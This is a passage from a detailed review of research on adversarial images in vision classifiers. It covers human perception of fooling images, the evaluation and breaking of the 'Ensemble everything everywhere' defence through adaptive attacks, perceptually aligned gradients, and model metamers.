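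The selection of images and foils in these experiments tended to lower agreement. In the fifth experiment, one of the researchers removed any image that simply depicted its class, and the team based the competing foils on labels that 20 other people had suggested for the images. People are likely to choose a foil that others have already suggested over the machine's label. Competing foils therefore test whether the machine's label is the best description of an image, while random foils test whether it is better than an arbitrary one. The first test is closer to the network's task, which was to choose one label from 1,000.

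### How much the original study claimed

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' comments alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and Firestone was one of the three reviewers. The reviewers asked whether the new analysis actually supported the original conclusion that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than people had assumed. One of them, who writes as an author of the original study, explains that this conclusion was a response to an earlier description of the fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Even a low rate of agreement refutes that description, and average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments.

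The same reviewer also objects that the researchers chose foils that looked to them like the pictures, and then found that other people preferred those foils. The original paper never claimed that people would choose the machine's label over all the others.

Dujmović and colleagues accept that their findings are consistent with the modest conclusion, but point out that the original paper claimed more. It called human and machine classification "robustly related", described the agreement as surprisingly universal, and took its second experiment as evidence against a superficial explanation. They add that the team that made the fooling images had claimed only that unrecognisable ones were possible, and had noted that some resembled their class.

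The modest conclusion still holds, but it is little help in judging whether the network's internal representation is robust. People agreed with the network most on images such as a "chainlink fence" that really does look like one. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis* makes the same point about the photographs with a noisy corner, where the patch sometimes contains a small picture of the assigned class. Such images are hardly adversarial, and agreement on them shows only that the network has learned something about how fences or milk cans look, which its accuracy on ordinary photographs had already shown.

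The two sides also disagree about why people can't read the most subtle perturbations. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone would see a gibbon in the panda picture, but suggested that the limits of the human eye might explain this, since a network receives exact pixel values. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced some patterns that people could decipher and others that they couldn't, and that some attacks change only an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. The reviewer who writes as an original author accepts this for the patterned images, but still thinks that the limits of eyesight could explain why people fail to decipher the images that look like static.

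### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

In those experiments people had time to reason about what a machine might have said. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) looked for overlap when people had almost no time. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), each followed by flashes of random black and white patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

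Elsayed and colleagues designed the perturbations to transfer to people. They attacked ten convolutional networks at once, all from the Inception and ResNet families, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also placed a layer in front of each network that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is four times the usual limit of 8 and large enough to notice.

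Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the experiment included two controls. One added the perturbation to the photograph upside down, which kept the same amount and type of noise but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbation changed the labels given by two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The other control offered participants only wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with a budget of 40, and have to answer "cat" or "dog".

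When both answers were wrong, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time in all three groups of images. When one answer was right, they made more mistakes with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later analysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size was 0.66, meaning the average difference was about two-thirds of the standard deviation. By comparison, the perturbations fooled the two networks not used in the attack 57% to 89% of the time.

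The extra mistakes alone don't prove that people saw something of the other animal. An aligned perturbation tends to break up the object's edges, so it can hide a cat without suggesting a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with unlimited time and still found more errors with aligned perturbations (13.5%) than with flipped ones (8.9%). They accept that hiding important parts of the image may explain some of the original effect. The test with two wrong answers is better evidence, because hiding the aeroplane would not favour "dog" over "cat". However, the bias in that test was significant only among faster responses.

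Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time resist these images because the brain can then use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked. But they also note that people with unlimited time may be vulnerable to different adversarial images, which attacks on this kind of network don't find.

### Two pictures and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues next tested smaller perturbations without a time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its content could not favour either one. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, which included the usual budget. The researchers used six networks to make the perturbations and designed them to keep working when the image was rotated, resized or shifted.

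The experiment had three versions, each with nearly 400 people. The table uses "cat" for the class in question and gives the 95% interval for how far people's choices exceeded 50%.

| Photograph | The two altered versions | Bias | Possible confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | More cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | 3 to 5 points | One version may just be sharper |
| Another object | Altered towards "cat", and with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | The first may look more distorted |
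| Another object | Altered towards "cat" and towards a third class, such as "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it differently |

The third version is the most convincing. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the clearer or noisier picture would choose the same one both times, and the two answers would cancel out. But people's choices changed with the question, so the perturbations must have contained something related to the class.

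The effect on people was small. At a budget of 2, they chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, with an effect size of about 0.18. A network that had not been part of the attack did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decided some choices and the rest were random, it decided about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. The study could detect such a small bias because it had hundreds of participants, who each made about 100 choices. People and this network also differed in which images biased them most, with a correlation between their biases across images of between 0.13 and 0.29.

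The study also compared two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, while self-attention networks, including vision transformers, can relate distant parts of an image directly. In the third design, the bias was 1.5 points for convolutional networks and 2.5 points for self-attention networks, but the difference was not significant. When people chose between one image from each kind, both altered towards the same class, they clearly preferred the self-attention version.

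Veerabadran and colleagues take the preference as a sign that self-attention networks represent images more as people do. Those networks relied somewhat more on shape in a separate test, and their perturbations contained more edges. But both images were aimed at the same class, so the experiment had no second question to check whether people were responding to the class or just to visible structure. The experiment that included this check found no reliable difference.

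### A small bias and a changed percept

A person can judge one omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still see two omelettes. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. They doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images, and think few could have named the class the machine assigned without a list of options. They also point out that a classifier's output can't show this distinction, because the classifier must pick one of its labels.

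To show that a perturbation has changed what people see, an experiment would have to show them a single image and let them name its original class, give another answer or say they can't tell. Among these studies, Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to this test when they asked people to classify single altered images. People made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation budget of 16. So in most cases, the perturbations that shifted people's choices between near-identical pictures didn't change which object they recognised.

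The difference also explains why these results don't contradict the experiment with robust models, where a standard model's perturbations barely affected people's answers. That experiment attacked a single network and let people choose the original animal. A bias of a few points between two equally wrong answers could easily disappear when people can also choose the right one.

### What the overlap says about the model

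If a result depends on which foils the experimenter chose, it mainly reflects the task. The same is true when people are asked to predict the machine's answer, because someone may correctly guess that a computer took a golden blob for a bagel without having the same impression. Zhou and Firestone reduced this worry by asking "What is this?" in one experiment and finding almost the same agreement with the machine. But as *An Adversarial (re)Analysis* points out, people may have been naming what they saw in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show that they had any insight into the machine.

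The choices that changed with the question are evidence about standard models, because they are hard to explain if every perturbation exploits quirks of one network's weights. Veerabadran and colleagues think both people and networks are sensitive to complex statistical patterns in natural images. They doubt that the bias comes from a structural similarity to the brain, since it appeared with two very different architectures. This fits the view that perturbations carry real evidence about the class, except that people seem to use a very small part of that evidence too. The result applies to perturbations designed to fool several networks at once, which favours widely shared features. An ordinary attack on one network may contain less that people respond to.

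None of this makes the model's representation more robust. In the invented program that told dogs from cats, the faint texture had 40 times the weight of the outline, so lowering the texture feature by 0.2 was enough to change the answer to "cat". A person who used the same two features but gave them equal weight would still see a dog, because the same change would lower an average dog's score only from 1.1 to 0.9. Shown both pictures and asked which is more cat-like, the person would tend to choose the altered one, as the program would. Both treat the altered texture as more cat-like, but the attack changes only the program's answer because the program gives texture so much more weight.

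## Whether attacks that people can read show that a model resists attack

Attacks on robust models tend to be readable, and some researchers have suggested that the converse also holds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024, along with an Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which states that a model will resist attack if attacks on it typically make sense to people. The defence became the best test of this hypothesis. Attacks on it were unusually readable, and within months other researchers had designed attacks specifically against it.

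### How the defence works

The defence first copies each image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which is always moving, so people never have to classify an object from one fixed frame.

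Linear probes then read a class from each layer, because an attack on the final label leaves most of the middle layers intact. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's favourite class gets 0, then shifts each class's scores so that its best result across the layers is 0. Each class's final score is its third-highest result. Here is an invented case in which an attacker has fooled one layer out of four:

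| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 4 (fooled) | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −3 |

The average gives "car" because one extreme score outweighs the rest, while CrossMax gives "dog".

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the layers' votes raised this to 53%, and combining three such models raised it to 72%. The best adversarially trained model at the time reached 73.71%, while this defence used no adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the defence reached 48%, compared with a previous best of about 43%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so they could be off by about eight points either way.

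### Why the readable attacks were persuasive

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own model, the images changed in ways people could understand. An attack towards "apple" turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down its middle. A cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an attack towards "dinosaur" made an elephant green and spiky. The same procedure produced recognisable objects from a plain grey image, but it produced noise when used on a standard network.

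*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why recognisable adversarial images looked like good evidence that a defence was robust. Attacks on models known to be robust produce such images too, so the defence seemed to rely on features that people use. The images also showed that an attacker could follow the model's gradients to a chosen class, at least with large changes. This seemed to rule out a faulty attack, the usual explanation when a defence looks too good.

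But the pear, cloud and elephant attacks could change each colour value by up to 128 of the 255 steps, 16 times the limit in the robustness test. Changes that large can nearly replace the picture. The result shows what following the model's gradients produces when large changes are allowed, but it is little evidence of whether some small change would also have worked.

In the same paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP-type models with perturbations built as a sum of coarse and fine layers, while adding noise and small shifts. These attacks were readable too, whereas a plain attack on the same kind of model produced noise. This further weakens the hypothesis, because it shows that readability can come from how someone builds the attack, even when the model is fragile. The defence applies much the same steps to its input. Any gradient that passes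 back through the low-resolution copies will contain coarse, smooth parts, whatever the network has learned, and this probably explains some of the readability.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks search for adversarial images by following the gradient of the model's loss upwards. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient at an image doesn't point usefully towards nearby adversarial images. The attack then fails to find these images even though they exist, so the model's robust accuracy looks higher than it is.

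Suppose the loss depends on the distance $d$ that an attacker has moved an image in some direction:

$$L(d) = d + 0.1\sin(100d)$$

Increasing $d$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss by about 0.95. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(100d)$, which is negative at 47% of points. An attack that starts at 0 and climbs in small steps stops at the first local maximum, at $d = 0.017$, where the loss has risen by only 0.12. An evaluator who saw only this result would think the model was robust.

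If the ripple comes from randomness in the defence, it falls in a different place on each run, and averaging over many runs flattens it. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. For a classifier $f_r$ with random settings $r$, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

In the example, this leaves a slope of about 1 everywhere, and the attack succeeds.

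Zhang and colleagues found that two parts of the defence caused masking. The first was the random noise and shifts. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, and most of these disappeared when they fixed the random settings or averaged over them. The second was CrossMax. In the dog-and-car table, raising the fooled layer's score for "car" from 20 to 21 doesn't change the output, because only the third-highest result counts. An attacker therefore gets no signal from that layer, and the layer that does count keeps changing during the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had checked for masking by removing and reordering CrossMax's steps, and concluded that masking was very unlikely.

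Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed a more direct check, which is to retrain a model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial image nearby, and then run the original attack. An adequate attack should find an adversarial image nearly every time, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

### The adaptive attack and its correction

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from existing methods. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' votes, attacked that easier model, and tried the resulting images on the original. They then averaged the gradients over random runs, and finally refined the images against the full defence in repeated rounds. In the first version of their paper, they reported that this lowered robust accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

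Those two figures were wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced them to a bug in the repeated rounds. Each round should have kept the image within 8/255 of the original photograph, but the code measured that limit from the previous round's output. The perturbation therefore grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after all 20. Zhang and co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. In February 2025 the team published a corrected version under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

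The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images from each dataset. The middle rows come from the first version, but each involves a single round, so the bug should not have affected them.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the version that averages the layers' votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
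| Same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Full adaptive attack, corrected | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The correction changed the final figures but not the conclusion, because most of the apparent robustness had disappeared before the stage that contained the bug. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had independently described a similar attack in a public comment.

The result also bears on the internal representation, because the defence relied on attacks on one layer leaving the others mostly unaffected. An attacker normally has to mislead several layers to change a CrossMax answer, and a single perturbation of at most 8/255 was usually enough to do this. The layers had seemed independent largely because they were attacked one at a time.

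Some of the successful perturbations still resembled the class that the model predicted, but others didn't seem to. Both readable attacks and small, unreadable ones therefore worked on this model, contrary to the hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues tested the public demonstration version, which is weaker than the best models in the original paper. Fort ran a correctly bounded adaptive attack on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. An undefended network achieves about zero, but if the true figure for the stronger version is near 20%, it is less than half of the original 48%.

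### When the attack changes what people see

Fort also questions the score. Some of the correctly bounded attacks that fooled the stronger model seemed to change what people saw as well. One changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". Fort showed both images to a lecture audience at EPFL in November 2024. Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the model. Fort argues that benchmarks should not count such attacks as failures, because the perturbation has changed the features that both people and the model use.

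This is right in principle. If people now see a road in the altered image, "road" is a reasonable answer, and it counts as an error only because the benchmark still uses the original photograph's label.

But there is little evidence that this happens often, only two images that Fort selected and the opinions of a lecture audience. People's answers depend heavily on which alternatives they are offered, as the experiments on fooling images showed. CIFAR pictures are also only 32 pixels across, so some are ambiguous before anyone attacks them, and Fort does not report what the audience made of the originals. On CIFAR-10, the attack turned the public version's answers from right to wrong on 78 of every 100 images. People would have to agree with the model on about 51 of those 78 to bring its accuracy back from 10.9% to 61.8%.

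A larger study suggests that the true share is much lower. It is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 images that fooled their own robust model. GPT-4 judged the images too, and an image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The 727 invalid images were of two kinds:

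- In 39% of them, about 284 images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The researchers call these deceptive.
- The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

Only the deceptive images fit Fort's description, and they make up about one in nine of the model's failures. Counting all of them as correct would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 76.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues instead removed all 727 invalid images, which raised it to 79.5%. By the same method, average human accuracy on the remaining images would be about 96%, so the model was still well behind people.

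The study used only three human judges, none of them independent, and looked at one dataset and at attacks on one model. But that model was among the most robust, and attacks on robust models change people's answers more than attacks on standard models do, so the share of deceptive images should, if anything, be lower for a less robust model.

Removing invalid images may also make the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack needs only one successful perturbation per image. If the one it finds erases the horse in a photo, another allowed perturbation might fool the model and leave the horse visible. A fair test would search only among changes that keep the original class visible. Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks of this kind, but nobody can yet define those changes with a formula.

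Their other finding supports Fort's complaint about the benchmark. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use, which is about the accuracy estimated for people on the same attacked images. The match could be partly luck, since the estimate for people assumes perfect scores on images the judges never saw. Still, a model that classified images exactly as people do would probably score well below 100% on this test.

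### Training a model to have readable gradients

One failed defence shows that readable attacks don't guarantee robustness. It leaves open whether making a model's gradients more readable would generally make the model more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training for readable gradients directly, without showing the network any attacked images. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

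$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is a reference direction in which the image $x$ should change to look more like class $t$. The added term is zero when the network's own gradient points the same way, and λ sets the weight of this term. The simplest choice of $g$ points from the image towards the average training image of class $t$. The best choice came from a diffusion model. Ganz and colleagues took the direction that makes a noisy image look more like class $t$ and subtracted the direction that makes it look more like any natural image, which leaves the part specific to the class.

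The diffusion version raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 0% to 24.0%, compared with 37.6% for adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the new method reached 43.5% at 4/255, while adversarial training reached 28.3%. Raising λ made the changes look more like the target class and also made the network more robust. This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, because the researchers changed the gradients and robustness then increased.

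The experiment doesn't quite isolate readability, because the added term also pushes the network to rely less on faint patterns that don't resemble any class. That would improve robustness whether or not people could read the attacks. The term lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 78.6%. Ganz and colleagues also judged readability by eye.

Their own vision transformers show that the link between aligned gradients and robustness can be weak. Training with the simpler choices of $g$ gave these models visibly better-aligned gradients than standard training did, yet their robust accuracy at 8/255 was only about 0.2%. Against a weaker attack, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, accuracy rose from about 1% to around 15%.

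### The right direction but too much sensitivity

A gradient has a direction and a length, and readability depends only on the direction. Robustness depends on both. If a model prefers the correct class $y$ to another class $t$ by some margin, the smallest $\ell_2$ change that reverses the order is roughly

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_t(x)}{\left\|\nabla_x\big(z_t(x) - z_y(x)\big)\right\|_2}$$

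With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 20, a change of 0.1 is enough to switch the model's answer from "dog" to "cat". The gradient may point towards a convincing cat, but a step of 0.1 is too small for anyone to notice. People see the cat only when the step is much longer, as it nearly always is in demonstrations of readable attacks. A model can therefore respond to the features people use, but far too strongly to resist small changes.

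Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found models that behave this way. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. At all four budgets, the gradients lined up with the object in the picture. When they then attacked the networks with a budget of 32/255, cats turned into dogs and trucks into cars. But robustness differed enormously:

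| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The attack took only ten steps, so a stronger one would probably lower these figures. The network trained at 1/255 is still somewhat robust, since it keeps about a third of its accuracy at 4/255 while the standard model keeps none. People can correctly infer from its readable gradients that it is less fragile than a standard model, but they can't tell how large a perturbation it can withstand, which they need to know if they rely on it.

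More recent work still finds a general correlation between robustness and recognisability. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) traces adversarial images to the very large range of inputs that a network classifies as examples of a concept, most of which look like noise to people. More robust networks had a narrower range. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that use a trained classifier to reconstruct private training data. More robust classifiers generally produced gradients with more recognisable structure. But some models that leaked little under a standard attack also had structured gradients, so the attack's poor result did not show that the gradients contained nothing to exploit.

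### An earlier defence with human-like features

The corrected evaluation cites ME-Net as an earlier defence that had readable gradients but little robustness. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that people recognise objects by their global structure, while adversarial perturbations are local. Their defence deletes pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest, using a method that works well when an image has a simple overall structure. This should break up the perturbation while preserving the object.

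In early tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial images made using a separately trained copy of the network cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 7.6%, but ME-Net's stayed at 91.8%. The activations just before ME-Net's output also clearly separated the classes, as one would expect of a robust representation.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then attacked ME-Net and 12 other defences from leading conferences. It circumvented all 13 and reduced most to the accuracy of a model with no effective defence. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but these were often borrowed from earlier work and not properly fitted to the new defence. The ME-Net activations that had looked well separated had been tested only against attacks made without access to the defence.

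Tramèr and colleagues also found that Sabour and colleagues' method of matching another image's activations often defeats programs that try to detect adversarial images. This is another reason to doubt the warning system that Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested.

### How much confidence readability should add

For a new defence that nobody has properly attacked, readable attacks are some evidence that it is robust. Suppose that 90% of defences that are robust at 8/255 have readable attacks, as do 30% of those that are not. These figures are invented, but the examples above show that the second can't be close to zero. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Zhang and colleagues say that every empirical defence not based on adversarial training has eventually failed, so the starting chance for a new one should be low. Someone who put it at 5% should raise it to about 14%. For an adversarially trained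 model that started at 80%, the same evidence would raise the chance to 92%, which is high mostly because the starting chance was high.

A model that scores well on a standard set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov et al. (2025) wanted to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, not promote a new defence. They put a small extra network in front of existing classifiers and trained it briefly. A random combination of such models, built on adversarially trained classifiers, had 90.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, far above any genuine result, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

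Once an adaptive attack has succeeded, the fact that people can read it should no longer count as evidence for the defence. If a correctly bounded attack leaves a model with 11% robust accuracy, that model is not robust within that perturbation budget, though any images whose content the attack really changed should not count against it.

The case for robustness becomes much stronger if a careful adaptive attack fails. Readable gradients add a little more, because they make it less likely that the attack failed for lack of a useful gradient, but they are a poor check for that problem. Following the gradients of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model smoothly turned a pear into two apples over 400 steps at 128/255, yet attacks that followed the same model's gradients got stuck at 8/255. A better check is to run the original attack on a model known to have adversarial images nearby, which doesn't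 depend on judging what the pictures look like.

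## Whether people recognise images that a model treats as the same

Adaptive attacks test a model's answers, which can stay correct even when its activations change a lot. Model metamers test the activations directly. They are synthetic images whose activations at one layer match those of a photograph.

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where it refers to lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Such lights exist because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. The main experiments on metamers of neural networks come from Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

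### Making a metamer

Feather and colleagues started each search from random noise. At every step, they compared the image's activations $A'$ at the chosen layer with the photograph's activations $A$, and changed the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the loss

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

Each image took 24,000 steps to generate, and the network's weights stayed fixed throughout. The loss contains no class label and does not compare the two images pixel by pixel. Sabour and colleagues matched activations in a similar way, but they started from a second photograph and kept every pixel close to it. A metamer search has no such limit, so it is not designed to make the result look unlike the original.

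If two images have the same activations at one layer of these networks, they also have the same activations at every later layer and receive the same label. The range of images that a network treats as the same therefore never shrinks with depth.

A metamer never matches its photograph exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept one only if the match was better than would be expected from comparing a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

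The invented program that tells dogs from cats shows why people can fail to recognise a good match. Its score is the outline plus 40 times the faint texture, which comes to 5 for an average dog. Suppose a search for an image with the same score starts with both measurements at 0 and changes each in proportion to its weight. It reaches a score of 5 with an outline of 0.003 and a texture of 0.125. The program gives this image the same score as the dog, but people see no dog because there is almost no outline. If the program used only the outline, the search would have to produce a dog's outline to match the score, and people would recognise it.

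### Recognition at successive layers

The human test used 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people put a metamer in the same category as its photograph, not whether the two looked identical. This is the fairer test, because people can tell two images apart by details that are irrelevant to naming the object, and a network trained only to name objects need not keep those details.

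Ten standard models failed this test. Metamers from early layers looked much like the photographs, but people recognised fewer of them at each later stage, and their performance was close to chance (6%) at the last layers. Their errors on the late-layer images showed no reliable pattern, so the images did not consistently resemble some other object. When the experiments took place, three of the first five models ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses to images.

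Four models trained without labels gave similar results, so the result does not depend on training with labels. Training on images with misleading textures makes a network rely more on shape, but two models trained this way had metamers that were just as hard to recognise, so a preference for texture over shape does not explain the result either. The same decline appeared in two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to people. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly excessive invariance in networks that process graphs, though without a human recognition test.

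### The gain from adversarial training

Adversarial training might not have helped at all. An adversarial image and an unrecognisable metamer are opposite failures, because people see no difference in the first case and the model registers none in the second. For a photograph $x$ and a layer with activations $\phi$, the two requirements are

$$\{x' : x' \text{ looks identical to } x\} \subseteq \{x' : \text{the model gives } x' \text{ and } x \text{ the same label}\}$$

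$$\{x' : \phi(x') \approx \phi(x)\} \subseteq \{x' : \text{people put } x' \text{ and } x \text{ in the same class}\}$$

Robustness to changes people can't see doesn't imply passing the metamer test, or vice versa. For example, a layer that gave every image the same activations would make the label perfectly stable, but it would fail the metamer test because every image would be a metamer of every other.

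Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models were significantly more recognisable than those from standard models. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit does not come from noisy training images alone. Feather and colleagues also added a term to the loss that favours smooth images, as researchers often do when they visualise networks. This made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

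People still recognised late-layer metamers from every model less often than photographs. The test probably understates the difference, because someone can pick the right icon out of 16 even when the image is badly distorted.

More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 could easily miss a moderate relationship, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with a fixed block modelled on the first visual area of the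 brain. The smoothing version's metamers were much more recognisable, mainly at its intermediate layers.

So a model's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well people recognise the images it treats as the same. Something else about adversarial training seems to produce most of the gain in recognition.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues showed each model's metamers to the other models. Like people, the other models generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained models. Across 219 layers of many vision models, the average accuracy of other models on a layer's metamers closely tracked human accuracy.

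The result suggests that much of the mismatch between networks and people is specific to each network. If all networks had learned the same invariances that people lack, they would have recognised each other's metamers while people saw noise. The result also suggests that adversarial training removes some of these network-specific invariances, since adding new ones would have made the metamers harder for other models to recognise.

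People might have individual peculiarities too, but nobody can check this by the same method, which requires full access to the activations. Feather and colleagues doubt that recognition has to involve such peculiarities, because changes in training and architecture reduced them considerably in models.

If the peculiarities differ between networks, an image that matches a photograph's activations in several networks at once should avoid most of those peculiarities. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusted an image for ten steps to match those activations in one network, moved to the next network for ten steps, and repeated the cycle 4,000 times. They matched layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

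With four convolutional networks, or with three adversarially trained ones, the images remained recognisable even at the deepest of these layers. People's average accuracy there was about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Accuracy was lower with sets of vision transformers. Ordinary transformers produced unnatural-looking images and adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images, but both kinds were hard to recognise.

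These scores come from about 25 other networks, not from people. Lukas and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that networks and people tend to recognise the same metamers, but that finding came from metamers made with one model at a time. It may not hold for images that already meet the criteria of several networks, because other networks may recognise those images more easily for reasons that don't apply to people.

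Even if people recognise the images, the networks' representations are no more like ours. An image that matches four networks is in the overlap of their sets of metamers, and each network still has all its unrecognisable metamers outside that overlap. The experiment does support the view that the worst mismatches are specific to individual networks.

### How the search affects the verdict

A layer has a vast number of metamers for any photograph, and an experiment tests only those its search happens to find. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that this explains why earlier researchers disagreed. Some had reported that late layers share almost nothing with human perception, while others had published pictures reconstructed from late layers that made good sense to people. They had used different losses, all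 of the general form

$$\frac{\|\phi(x_t) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x_t)\|_2} + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph, $x$ is the image under construction, and $R$ is an added term with weight λ. Feather and colleagues used no added term in their main experiments. Researchers who visualise networks often add one that favours smooth or natural-looking images. Nanda and colleagues introduced one that favours images that look unlike the photograph while the activations still match. They compare the results to controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two systems disagree.

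To measure how different two pictures look, this term uses LPIPS, which is based on the activations of image networks and tracks human judgements fairly well. They also used LPIPS to score the results, by calculating the share of synthetic images that were closer to the photograph than to the noise the search started from. The table gives that share for networks trained on CIFAR-10, using activations just before the output.

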